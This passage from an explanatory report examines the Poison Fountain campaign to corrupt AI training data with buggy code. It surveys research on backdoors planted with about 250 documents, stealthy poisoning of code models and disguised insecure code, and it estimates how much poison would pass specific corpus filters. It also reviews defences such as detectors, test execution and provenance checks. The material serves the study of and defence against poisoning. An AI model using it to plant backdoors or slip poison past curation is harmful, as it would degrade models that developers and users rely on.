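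This is to be expected of rules that look for clutter, since nearly all of the poisoned code (99.7%) was grammatically valid and it referred to missing libraries less often than ordinary code did. The filters were no better at detecting poison that researchers had already shown can change a model's behaviour. In an attack on code completion, poisoned files passed the filters at most 3.3 percentage points less often than clean versions of the same files.

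Poison Fountain's code doesn't normally go through a pipeline like StarCoder2's, because the service sends code to web crawlers, while StarCoder2's developers collected files from public repositories. The 93.6% therefore assumes that somebody, perhaps using Slopinator, has first uploaded the code to a site like GitHub. The inclusion rate for this route is the share of the code that people upload, multiplied by the share of those uploads that a corpus builder collects, multiplied by 0.936. Nobody has measured the first two shares, and if hardly anyone uploads the code, the inclusion rate is close to zero.

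Zhang and colleagues didn't run the code through the pipelines for web text, so its chance of surviving on the route that volunteers use is also unknown. Common Crawl stored ten of the code documents, and all ten passed the StarCoder2 filters. But they would reach those filters only if a developer extracted code from web pages and treated it like repository files.

All four pipelines are public, and the leading laboratories may have much better private ones. Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers check imported functions, program behaviour and factual claims, and use what campaigners disclose online to identify bad sources. They didn't train a model on Poison Fountain's output, so they can't say whether it would do harm if it got through.

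### Arguments for and against

Supporters give several reasons for taking part. In atomic128's thread, one saw poisoning as a way to make companies pay for data, because those that paid would get clean copies. Another poster replied that the project's statement offers no such deal and simply treats AI as a threat. A third thought that any period of AI getting worse gives people time to stop it altogether, and a fourth hoped that people would stop trusting what language models write.

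Stuff's *In the face of rampant AI is data poisoning a new form* (2026) places poisoning in a tradition of sabotage by workers, such as hotel staff who put salt in sugar bowls and farm workers who broke machinery. The comparison works best if AI companies suffer most of the damage, but critics think other people would. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that the systems used by hospitals, banks and government agencies are more attractive targets, because they often depend on narrower data and have fewer security checks. When somebody on Hacker News worried that a person could die after following a poisoned model's medical advice, a supporter answered that asking a model for such advice is already unsafe. That may be a reason not to rely on models, but it doesn't justify making them more dangerous for people who do.

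Another objection is that poisoning may help the largest companies. They can pay for better filters and already have data from before the campaign, while a small open project is more likely to depend on public pipelines like those Zhang and colleagues tested. One Hacker News poster asked whether the campaign would entrench the oligopoly. Another noted that industry insiders often own shares in those companies and hinted that this might be the real motive, but offered no evidence.

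In *AI poisoning*, a post on a Polish digital humanities blog, Wilkowski (2026) accepts that people can often manipulate models, but doubts that this counts as resistance to the exploitation of creative work or to the flood of machine-made text. Poison Fountain arguably adds to that flood.

Site owners can also obstruct crawlers without spreading errors. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from unwanted traffic, built its own crawler trap in 2025. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Data Poisoning* (2025), the trap's pages are unrelated to the protected site but use real scientific facts to avoid spreading misinformation, although nobody had shown how well this works. This approach suits site owners who want crawlers to go away, but not Poison Fountain's organisers, who need crawlers to take the material and learn from it.

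People also disagree about how much bad pretraining data matters. One sceptic on Hacker News said most recent progress had come from reinforcement learning after pretraining, which poisoned web pages barely affect. Another poster agreed in part but pointed out that developers still have to retrain on fresh data to keep a model up to date. That poster thought poisoning would at least make curation more expensive.

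Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that AI companies are willing to accept some poison to get the natural language that people write on sites like Reddit. Reddit excuses r/poisonai as satire, but it would find it hard to excuse r/PoisonFountain the same way. Banning r/PoisonFountain wouldn't stop the poisoning, though, because the subreddit mostly promotes and discusses a service that runs elsewhere.

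In April 2026 a Hacker News poster compared the contest to e-mail spam, arguing that companies like Google once invested heavily in keeping spam out but have since lost some of their motivation. Model developers currently have far more resources and stronger incentives than the people trying to poison their data, so each attack sets them back only temporarily, but the poster wondered whether that advantage would last. The campaign depends heavily on one developer, who could also lose interest.

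## Training experiments on how much bad data changes a model

Nobody seems to have published results from training a model on Poison Fountain's output. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers added bad data to their own models' training sets and measured the change. The amount needed varied greatly with the type of harm. A few hundred documents can plant a backdoor, but in one experiment a model trained on code with almost a tenth of its files broken scored about as well as one trained without the broken files.

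### A backdoor from 250 documents

UK AISI's 250-document result comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making good use of a fixed computing budget. The other half, all in the two smaller sizes, got half or twice that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training data.

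The backdoor made a model write gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it without post-training. They used perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, and counted an attack as a success if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase was above 200 at every model size.

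The share of poisoned text made almost no difference. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model saw over 20 times as much clean text but was just as easy to backdoor, possibly because larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution.

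Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. To save computing time, they continued training a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters, with poison making up between 0.1% and 5% of the data. The attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, whatever their share of the data. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to answer harmful requests if a trigger was present. Here too, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned ones needed.

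### How well a backdoor lasts

Further training on clean text weakened the German backdoor, but slowly. Once the backdoor worked almost every time, the researchers continued training for at least 1,700 steps without poison. The success rate fell at different speeds depending on how they had spread the poison through the earlier training. One version faded faster than another at first but worked more often after 3,000 steps. They compared only three versions and drew no conclusion about what makes a backdoor last.

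Developers also post-train a model before release, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training. The earlier evidence they cite is mixed. A different Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that gibberish backdoors survived post-training, but their models had at most 7 billion parameters, and the larger ones were trained on less text than is usual for their size. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors were more likely to persist in large models, but inserted theirs after pretraining. Planted preferences may be more fragile, since instruction tuning removed most of the effect in Graf and colleagues' experiments.

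Producing gibberish is also about the simplest behaviour a backdoor could trigger. An attacker who wanted a coding agent to do something harmful in one situation might need far more examples, a question Souly and colleagues leave open. Their largest training set was 260 billion tokens, about a nineteenth of The Stack v3. The experiment is strong evidence that a small, fixed number of documents can plant a simple backdoor during pretraining, but much weaker evidence about the models companies release.

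### How much bad code makes a model worse

General degradation probably depends on the share of bad data. Most researchers who study this add random noise, which is easy to control. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026), for example, describes adding random tokens to part of the data for Meta's Llama 4 to see when training breaks down. *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) uses a model with 160 million parameters and several kinds of corruption, including shuffled tokens.

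Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, trained translation and general text models on data with different amounts of noise. The models' loss, a measure of how badly they predict the next token, rose steadily as the data got worse, but moderate corruption did little damage. The useful amount of data also shrank more slowly than its quality. By their account, a 10% fall in quality should reduce the data's value by less than 10%, and a developer can make up for it with more data or a larger model.

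A plausible bug is quite different from random noise, and nobody seems to have published a pretraining experiment that adds deliberately buggy code in measured amounts. The closest substitute is an experiment that removes bad code. Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, continued the training of Llama 3.1 8B on about 50 billion tokens, 16% of them Python code. They repeated this with different versions of the code and tested each model on HumanEval and on HumanEval+, which uses the same problems with stricter tests:

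| Python files in the training data | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| All files | 36.9% | 31.4% |
| Without files that failed to compile | 37.9% | 31.1% |
| Also without files that scored poorly on a style check | 39.5% | 33.2% |

The files that failed to compile made up 9.7% of the total. Removing them raised the HumanEval score by a point and lowered the other score by 0.3. HumanEval has 164 problems, so a point is fewer than two problems. The HumanEval score was also 0.6 to 3.0 points higher without these files at all four earlier checkpoints. The files therefore probably did some harm, but not much. The style check removed another third of the files, and the scores rose by about two points.

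These small effects are reassuring for developers, but the comparison has weaknesses. Llama 3.1 could already program, so bad data was less likely to hurt its performance than a new model's. Some of the files that failed to compile were probably sound programs in Python 2, an older version of the language that the researchers' compiler rejects. Code containing a volunteer's bug, such as a wrong sign in an orbital calculation, usually compiles, so this experiment didn't isolate the kind of mistake Poison Fountain spreads.

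Fine-tuning experiments also found that ordinary bad code does limited damage, though models differ. In *Quality In, Quality Out* (2025), a model solved 39% of HumanEval before fine-tuning, 51% after fine-tuning on a full set of functions and 50% after fine-tuning on a cleaned version of the same set. The low-quality functions therefore did no measurable harm on this test. In *MANTRA* (2025), two 7-billion-parameter models learned to describe code in words from noisy examples. StarCoder2's performance dropped very little, while Qwen2.5-Coder's dropped significantly. The same share of bad data could therefore harm one company's model but barely affect another's.

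Average scores can also hide specific errors. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) compares what code models write with the bugs and fixes in their training data. The data contained more fixes than bugs overall, but the models reproduced the buggy versions more often. They did so most when the data contained a bug but not its fix, and having only the fix in the data helped just a little. The researchers observed existing models without adding or removing bugs, so the bugs may have been common for some other reason, such as being the simplest way to write the line. Still, a crowd probably has its best chance with code that nobody else has corrected, much as Google bombs worked best on phrases that nobody else wanted.

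### Attacks on code models

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data poisoning, in which the attacker only supplies data, from model poisoning, in which the attacker also controls the training. People who publish code can attempt data poisoning, but they don't control what the developer does with the data. Many of the most alarming results for code models involve attackers with much more control.

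Researchers first attacked code completion, in which a model suggests the next lines as a programmer types. Schuster and colleagues (2021) got two models to recommend an insecure form of encryption. Their attack took effect whenever a programmer used an encryption function, so it was easy to notice and closer to a planted preference than to a backdoor. Aghakhani and colleagues (2024) then developed a stealthier attack that led models to suggest insecure code. The poisoned files that got past StarCoder2's filters in the tests by Zhang and colleagues came from this attack.

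A few examples can also be enough to backdoor a model that works with code. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, fine-tuned three small models to write descriptions of Java functions. They planted a backdoor with 20 poisoned examples among 454,451, and in a set of 300,000, 20 were enough for it to work more than 80% of the time. A widely used defence detected none of the poisoned examples. The training data came from a public collection of GitHub code, so a stranger's file could conceivably end up in such a set. But an attacker would have to get 20 files into the specific collection a developer uses for fine-tuning, which is much harder than getting them into a general crawl.

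In the most effective recent attack, the attacker trains the model. In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned open code models with 14 billion to 70 billion parameters to write insecure code in response to a trigger. The trigger is a property of the programmer's existing code, so nobody has to type a special phrase. They used between 13,638 and 32,706 training examples for each of five security weaknesses. In the best case, when the trigger was present, the model wrote code with the intended weakness 95% of the time, and its scores on ordinary programming tests fell by less than 6%.

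An attacker would then publish the model and hope that programmers download it. A crowd that feeds bad files to crawlers can't do this, because it doesn't control how a company fine-tunes its models. Tran and colleagues also found that insecure code from public projects didn't work well as poison, because it was of low quality and did too many different things, so they had to generate a large set of examples instead. This is another reason to doubt that a loosely organised crowd could get a similar result with whatever bad code its members already have.

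In *Train in Vain*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) wanted to let the owner of a code collection publish it while preventing others from using it to improve their models. They altered 10% of a set of 100,000 Java functions, leaving every function working correctly. Models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters then gained little or nothing from fine-tuning on the set, even after several kinds of cleaning. Developers with permission would get a clean copy, an arrangement one Poison Fountain supporter had imagined.

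This is the clearest evidence that poison can make code less useful for training in general, but the poisoning took 10,000 functions in a fairly small set, and the owner controlled all of it. The attack also stops a model from improving, which is easier than making it worse at something it already does well. An earlier method, CoProtector, changed code much more crudely and often left it unable to compile. According to Xiao and colleagues, CoProtector blocked the improvement only when the owner had poisoned every file. When some files were clean, models still learned a good deal from them.

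### The theory of collective action

In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) worked out how large a group must be to change what a company's model learns. Such a group might be gig workers who alter their own data so that a platform's algorithm treats them better. Each member adds an agreed signal to their data, such as unusual formatting, and pairs it with the answer the group wants. If the group succeeds, the model gives that answer whenever the signal appears. A backdoor works the same way, with the trigger as the signal.

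Let $\alpha$ be the group's share of the training data, and let $\xi$ be the share of everyone else's data that already contains the signal. Suppose the company's model makes the best possible predictions from its data. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of related research, gives the lower limit on the group's chance of success, $S$, as

$$S(\alpha) \geq 1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\xi$$

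The term after the minus sign is the ratio of honest examples with the signal to examples from the group. Suppose a training set has a million documents and the group wrote 100 of them, so $\alpha$ is 0.0001. If the signal appears in one honest document in a million, there is about one honest example to the group's 100. The limit is then 1 − 0.01, so the group succeeds at least 99% of the time.

Now suppose the signal is common and appears in one honest document in a hundred. About 10,000 honest documents contain it, or 100 for each of the group's documents. The limit is 1 − 100, or −99, which guarantees nothing. The group could still succeed if the honest documents disagree, but if they mostly agree, the model will follow them.

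The formula can also be rearranged to give the share that would guarantee a 90% success rate:

$$\alpha = \frac{\xi}{0.1+\xi}$$

For the rare signal this is about 0.001%, or 10 documents in a million. For the common one it is 9.1%, or about 91,000.

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory with more than 2,000 training runs on nearly 30,000 freelancers' résumés. The model predicted each person's skills. When the group could change both the text of its résumés and the skills listed as correct answers, it controlled the model's predictions with fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training résumés, or less than 0.5%. When it could change only the text, it needed between 1% and 5% of the résumés, and even then it couldn't reliably control the model's top prediction. The group had more success when the researchers scrambled some of the correct answers, because the honest data then counteracted the group's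 changes less.

People who publish code are in the stronger position because a language model learns to predict the next piece of text, and they write both the context and what follows it. If the theory carried over exactly, a crowd would need to get 120 documents into the corpus to plant a preference about an obscure library that has a dozen honest examples, and 10 million documents for a subject that has a million.

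The theory probably doesn't carry over neatly. It is about models that choose a label, and it leaves out filters. It also assumes that the model learns perfectly from its data. If that were true, one document would be enough for a signal that nobody else uses, but 100 weren't enough in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) extends the theory and finds that a group's absolute size matters as well as its share. Larger platforms may therefore be more vulnerable, because the same share of their users is a larger group.

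Hardt and colleagues also considered why anybody would join. Suppose taking part costs a person $c$, success is worth $S$ to each member, and people who stay out still get a fraction $\gamma$ of that benefit. Joining is worthwhile only if $S - c > \gamma S$, or

$$S > \frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

If the burden of joining is a tenth of the benefit of success and outsiders get half that benefit, it makes sense to join once the group's chance of success is above 20%. But a successful poisoning campaign benefits everyone who wants AI models to get worse, whether or not they helped. If outsiders get 95% of the benefit, joining would require a 200% chance of success, which is impossible. Self-interest of this kind can't explain why people volunteer for Poison Fountain. They must get something from taking part, just as the bloggers who linked to Bush's biography enjoyed the joke.

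### 250 documents compared with 1% of a corpus

The difference between the amounts of bad data needed for a backdoor and for general degradation is easiest to see in a corpus the size of The Stack v3, which has about 4.9 trillion tokens. The table is based on three assumptions: 250 documents would still be enough for a backdoor at that scale, 1% of the tokens would be enough to degrade a model, and both kinds of document average 1,680 tokens. It also uses a crowd of 1,000 members and a rate of one published document in ten reaching the finished corpus, both chosen only for illustration.

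| | Simple backdoor | General degradation |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned tokens in the corpus | 420,000 | 49 billion |
| Share of the corpus | 0.000009% | 1% |
| Poisoned documents in the corpus | 250 | 29 million |
| Documents to publish | 2,500 | 290 million |
| Documents per member | 2 or 3 | 290,000 |

The 1% is a guess, and the experiment by Fujii and colleagues suggests that it may be too low. Files that failed to compile did the model little harm, even though they made up almost 10% of the code in their data and about 1.6% of all the data, assuming those files were of average length.

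Getting that much bad code into a corpus would be far harder than producing it. At its target rate, Poison Fountain would produce an amount equal to 1% of The Stack v3 in about four hours. At Common Crawl's early 2026 rate of 14 documents in six months, collecting 250 of them would take about nine years, and collecting 29 million would take about a million years. The AI companies' own crawlers may store many more, but they would have to store vastly more for the campaign to approach 1%.

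## Filtering a code corpus in 2026

A file that a crowd gets into a crawl still has to pass the developer's filters. Tu and colleagues released the UltraData-Code corpus in October 2026, and it is a useful case because they published file counts for nearly every stage. They aimed to make models better at programming, and none of their filters targets deliberate poison.

### UltraData-Code, stage by stage

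Tu and colleagues started with about 192 million public GitHub repositories and kept only the latest version of each. The table shows how many files remained after each stage. Only 11 programming languages went through the last stage. The figures for that stage are calculated from the published retention rates.

| Stage | All files | Python files |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | 7.78 billion | 1.20 billion |
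| Cleaning by file type | 7.11 billion | 1.05 billion |
| Near-duplicate removal | 3.98 billion | 575 million |
| Learned selection | 235 million | 75 million |

Screening left about 85 million repositories. It removed very large files, damaged text and folders that usually hold other people's libraries. Tu and colleagues say the content checks test whether a file is usable text, not whether it compiles or gives the right answer, so a readable program with a wrong formula would pass.

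The cleaning stage applies one of nine sets of rules, depending on the file type. Some rules repair a file, for instance by deleting passwords. Others reject it, and one removed about 137 million files that were marked near the top as generated by a program. StarCoder2's similar pipeline let through 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code.

Tu and colleagues dropped 472 million data files, then removed about 2.7 billion files as near-duplicates. Their rule keeps the most-starred half of each group of near-duplicates, so it is weak against plain repetition. If a crowd published 1,000 near-copies of one file, about 500 would stay in the corpus, whereas Hugging Face's rule for The Stack v3 would leave one.

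Learned selection is by far the strictest stage, but it selects more by subject than by quality. A file must score well for algorithmic content and at least 3 out of 10 for quality, and 92% of the Python files meet the quality threshold. To see what each part contributed, Tu and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on differently selected Python code. It solved 25.2% of a set of short Python problems after training on unselected code, 24.0% after selection by quality alone, 37.1% after selection by algorithmic content alone, and 43.1% with the full method. None of these scores measures whether the algorithm in a file is correct.

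Suppose a crowd gets 10,000 different Python files through screening, and the later stages treat them like any other Python. Cleaning would leave about 8,800 and selection about 1,100, well above the 250 documents used to plant a backdoor in UK AISI's experiments. Their share of the Python files would rise by about 80%, because near-duplicate removal takes out 45% of ordinary files and none of theirs. The files rejected at selection could still be used for training, because Tu and colleagues offer the larger set, from before selection, for general pretraining.

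Tu and colleagues checked their programming exercises even less. A language model wrote the exercises from about 81 million of the selected files, and they kept 99.95% of the results because they checked only that each had a task, explanation, solution and tests. Running the tests would be an obvious next step, but the same model wrote the tests and the solutions, so it could make the same mistake in both.

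Developers have good reason to filter this heavily even if nobody is trying to poison their data. In a longer training run, the model solved 27.0% of the Python problems after training on unselected code, 47.0% after training on selected code and 57.1% when exercises replaced half of the selected code. An improvement this large pays for the filtering, whereas few of Google's defences against spam could pay for themselves so directly.

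### Compiling code and resolving its imports

Compiling a file is the test that takes the least computation to check whether it could work at all, but it would remove very little of Poison Fountain's output, since nearly all of that code is grammatically valid. Fujii and colleagues removed many more Python files with a linter, which checks code against style rules, than by compiling, but nobody seems to have tried a linter on Poison Fountain's code.

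Some languages are easier to check than others. Python can compile a single file, but a C++ file usually needs other parts of its project. *MuninAI* (2026) describes an AI system for research groups that runs the Python it writes, only compiles its C++, and only parses and lints its R. The system labels each result with the check it passed, so that users don't mistake a weak check for a strong one. Checks on a corpus that covers dozens of languages would be just as uneven.

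A curator could also check whether the libraries that a program imports exist. This check takes little compute, but filtering with it would backfire against Poison Fountain. Zhang and colleagues couldn't resolve an import in 3.0% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 10.0% of the files from The Stack, an earlier open corpus. If poison made up 1% of a corpus, removing every file with an unresolved import would raise the poison's share to about 1.08%. Legitimate programs probably fail the check more often because they import private or discontinued modules.

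Zhang and colleagues recommend going further and checking whether programs use imported functions correctly, though this is still only a proposal. The check would be more useful, because misused functions were among the most common faults in Poison Fountain's code. It would also be much harder, since a function's correct use can change between versions of a library and many files don't record which version they need.

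### Running code and its tests

Running a program exposes crashes that compiling misses, but a program can finish without crashing and still give the wrong answer. The orbital code that a Poison Fountain supporter posted on Hacker News uses the wrong radius for the Earth, yet it might never crash. A test that compares its result with a known answer could catch the error.

Most tests are hard to run because they need an environment with the right versions of everything the project depends on. *Dockerless* (2026) calls building such environments "prohibitively expensive" and notes that many real projects have no usable tests or can't be set up the same way twice. Running strangers' code is also risky. Even importing a Python file executes part of it, so developers have to run it in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach.

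AI agents can now build many of these environments. For *Feyospace-v1* (2026), an agent attempted 27,502 coding tasks and produced a working environment for 79.0% of them. The developers accepted an environment only if the relevant tests failed before a known fix and passed after it. They had already filtered the tasks, so the success rate for ordinary repositories would surely be lower. *ProgramGym* (2026) also starts from a narrow selection, taking only repositories with a licence and clear evidence of how to build them.

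Doing this for a whole corpus could be expensive. If each repository's environment cost one dollar, environments for the 85 million repositories in UltraData-Code would cost $85 million. A project's tests also usually come from the same people as its code, so they are poor evidence about a project that somebody set up to deceive.

Developers have instead documented running tests in post-training, where they need far fewer projects and the model earns a reward when its code passes. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) reports first running all 14,601 of its environments and marking those that consistently failed as invalid. Even at this scale, running the tests takes a lot of computing. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *ScaleBox* that existing sandboxes are neither accurate nor efficient enough when many programs run at once. Part of their solution is to automatically generate special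 checkers for problems with more than one right answer.

This kind of training should correct some of what a model learned from bad code, because the model gets no reward when a bug such as a wrong sign makes its code fail. It would do less about an insecure function that passes every test, or about a planted preference for one library when either would work. A backdoor might also survive if its trigger never appears in the training tasks. The method is hard to apply to work without a clear right answer, such as designing an interface. Nobody seems to have measured how much pretraining poison this training removes.

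Developers disagree about whether they can avoid the cost of running code. *Dockerless* proposes training a model to judge whether a change fixes a problem, without an environment. *Feyospace-v1* requires real execution before accepting an environment, because a learned judge has blind spots that the trained model would inherit. That caution seems right for filtering out poison, since the judge may have learned from the same corpus.

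### Having a model review or rewrite the code

A language model can read code in any language without any setup. Reading all of The Stack v3 once would cost $490,000 at an illustrative price of ten cents per million tokens, or $24.5 million at five dollars. A leading laboratory could probably afford either, so accuracy is the bigger obstacle. Even the best reviewer that Zhang and colleagues tested missed about a fifth of the defective Poison Fountain documents.

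Deliberately disguised flaws are even harder to filter out. CodeBreaker, an attack on code models, used a language model to rewrite insecure code so that reviewers would miss it. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that such code can get past standard security tools, language models and human inspection. Preparing it takes far more care than most volunteers are likely to take, but one skilled person could supply it to many others.

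Fujii and colleagues also had a 70-billion-parameter language model score Python files, mainly for readability and style. Training on the high-scoring files improved results by less than one point over the linter alone, so they had the same model rewrite the files instead, which took only 22% more compute than scoring them.

The rewriting had two steps. In the first, the rewriting model improved names, structure and error handling, which raised the trained model's scores on HumanEval and HumanEval+ by 7 to 9 points. In the second, the rewriting model replaced slow algorithms and made each file work without the rest of its project, which added another 5 or 6 points. Rewriting therefore helped much more than the filters had. But scores on MBPP, another set of programming problems, fell by about 10 points after the first step, because the trained model had learned tidy function names that didn't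 match the ones in the tests.

Rewriting might repair many of a crowd's mistakes, especially missing libraries and obvious slips. But a faithful rewrite of a wrong formula tidies the code and keeps the error. Fujii and colleagues warn that rewriting may preserve biases in the original data and add the rewriting model's own preferences. When Graf and colleagues tested rewriting on web text, it removed almost all the backdoor triggers but left about two thirds of the planted preferences. Nobody seems to have repeated that test on code, and Fujii and colleagues tried their method only on Python.

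### Detectors made for poisoned code

*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested three detectors on poison that has no trigger. The study fine-tuned three small models on 1,200 examples to write Python from plain-English descriptions. In up to 20% of the examples, insecure code replaced secure code that did the same job, and the description did not change.

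Two of the detectors examine how the trained model represents each example. Spectral signatures looks for examples that lie unusually far out along the directions in which the examples vary most. Activation clustering sorts the examples into two groups by the activity they produce inside the model, in the hope that one group will be the poison. The third detector, Semgrep, searches the code for known insecure patterns without using the model.

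Improta scored them with a measure called F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here $P$ is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, and $R$ is the share of poisoned examples that the detector flags. Semgrep flagged 35 of the 60 poisoned examples in the set, along with 80 clean ones. So $P$ is 35/115 (0.30), $R$ is 35/60 (0.58), and F1 is 0.40 out of a possible 1.

| Poisoned examples | Poisoned examples Semgrep flagged | Clean examples Semgrep flagged | F1 |
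|---|---|---|---|
| None | none to find | 91 | not defined |
| 60 (5%) | 35 | 80 | 0.40 |
| 120 (10%) | 73 | 62 | 0.57 |
| 240 (20%) | 149 | 38 | 0.70 |

The other two, spectral signatures and activation clustering, did worse. Even with 20% poison, their best F1 scores were 0.34 and 0.40. On clean data, one version of activation clustering flagged 61% of the examples. Semgrep found about 60% of the poison at each level, and its scores rose with the poison level because more of the examples it flagged were poisoned.

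The 91 false alarms, 7.6% of the clean set, would be a serious problem in a real corpus. At that rate, Semgrep would wrongly flag about 44 million of the 575 million Python files left in UltraData-Code after near-duplicate removal. If the corpus contained 250 insecure poisoned files, Semgrep would catch about 150 of them, or one for every 290,000 honest files lost. Improta's examples all came from a dataset about security, so ordinary code might set off fewer alarms. The models were also small and the training set was tiny, so larger models might separate the poison better.

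Yan and colleagues got much better results in 2026 with CodeScan, which examines the finished model instead of its training data. CodeScan adds the same token to the end of many unfinished programs, has the model complete them, and repeats this with other tokens. After certain tokens, a poisoned model tends to write the same insecure code whatever the program. CodeScan compares the structure of the outputs, ignoring differences in names, and has a language model check any recurring structure for a particular security flaw.

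Across tests on 117 models, CodeScan's average F1 was about 0.98, and in the main comparison it flagged every poisoned model. It also wrongly flagged 7.4% of clean models, apparently two false alarms in 27 scans, so the true rate is uncertain. BAIT, an earlier scanner designed for ordinary language models, wrongly flagged 70%. CodeScan took about 58 minutes per scan on average. Having the language model inspect all the outputs without first comparing their structure was nearly as accurate but took three times as long.

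The developer has to specify which flaw CodeScan should look for, and Yan and colleagues tested it on three. They poisoned between 1% and 5% of the fine-tuning data, a much larger share than a crowd is likely to reach in a pretraining corpus. A positive result doesn't identify the poisoned files, so the developer still has to find them or train the behaviour out of the model. Because CodeScan looks for security flaws, it wouldn't detect that a model had become slightly worse at geometry.

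A scan can also turn up a backdoor that nobody planted. *Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that trigger-like behaviour was common across 44 scenarios in code models trained on clean data. One cause is coincidence in the training data, such as a variable name that happens to appear mostly in faulty programs. Unlearning, which means further training to remove a known behaviour, worked against these natural backdoors, but the other defences tested didn't work consistently. A developer can therefore fix such a fault without knowing whether anyone put it there, but the fault alone isn't proof of an attack.

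### Provenance records already in use

Provenance checks filter files by where they came from, which avoids having to recognise bad code. The simplest check uses the date of the snapshot. UltraData-Code's downloads ended in October 2025, before Poison Fountain began. This cutoff also excludes recent code. The archive was already a year old when the corpus was released, and it has nothing about libraries that appeared in 2026.

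Developers can also pin each project they use to an exact version, as *ProgramGym* does, so that nobody can change it later. This takes very little effort, but it also preserves any poison already in that version.

An outside archive lets a curator compare a repository with earlier copies. Tu and colleagues note that The Stack v2, released in 2024, took its code from Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of public software. Software Heritage calculates each file's identifier from its contents, so any change produces a different identifier. Comparing identifiers could expose repositories like those in the PolinRider campaign, where attackers changed old commits but kept the original authors and dates. UltraData-Code's own archive doesn't allow this comparison because it has only one version of each repository. New projects have no earlier copies, so a curator who required one would have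 to leave them out for a while.

Licences are the most common provenance check, but they do little against poison, because someone who wants a model to train on bad code will give permission. Li and colleagues trained StarCoder only on repositories whose licences allow free reuse, and removed the code of 44 people who had opted out. They did this to respect programmers' rights, though it meant losing all the code without such a licence.

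Tu and colleagues don't report using their records of owners, dates and stars to exclude anyone, except when choosing among near-duplicates. That may be wise, because a five-star minimum made the SantaCoder models worse. ByteDance used project history for Seed-Coder, but only to choose commits.

### Provenance checks that are only proposals

A signed commit carries a cryptographic signature that shows who approved that exact version of the code. Requiring signatures would make it harder to slip bad code into someone else's project, unless the attacker also had the owner's key. It wouldn't stop volunteers from signing their own bad code, and it would exclude every honest programmer who doesn't sign. No published corpus seems to require them.

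Curators could also start from programmers with long, honest records and extend trust to the projects they contribute to, much as TrustRank did with websites. This would exclude code from newcomers, since nobody has vouched for them yet. A milder version would hold back code from new accounts for a year, which would give GitHub time to remove bad repositories but leave some of the most recent code out of the corpus.

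A developer with enough money could buy private code from established companies, since strangers can't add to it. The seller has to control what goes into the code, though, because paying a site like Reddit for its content doesn't stop strangers from posting there.

Zhang and colleagues suggest using campaigners' own announcements to identify bad sources, which takes much less work. Blocking the three sites they traced through Reddit would take almost no effort, but it would miss the two undisclosed sites run by Iocaine's developer, which supplied 88.5% of all the generated documents they found in Common Crawl. One of these is the tool's documentation site, so a curator who looked beyond Reddit could have found it easily.

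Ordinary volunteers' websites are harder to filter because they probably also contain honest pages, which would be lost if the whole site were blocked. If one accusation were enough to get a site blocked, people could also use the blocklist against sites they dislike, as site owners feared spammers would do with Google's Penguin penalties. Campaigners could respond to a blocklist by keeping their sites secret, but hiding what they are doing would make it harder to recruit a crowd.
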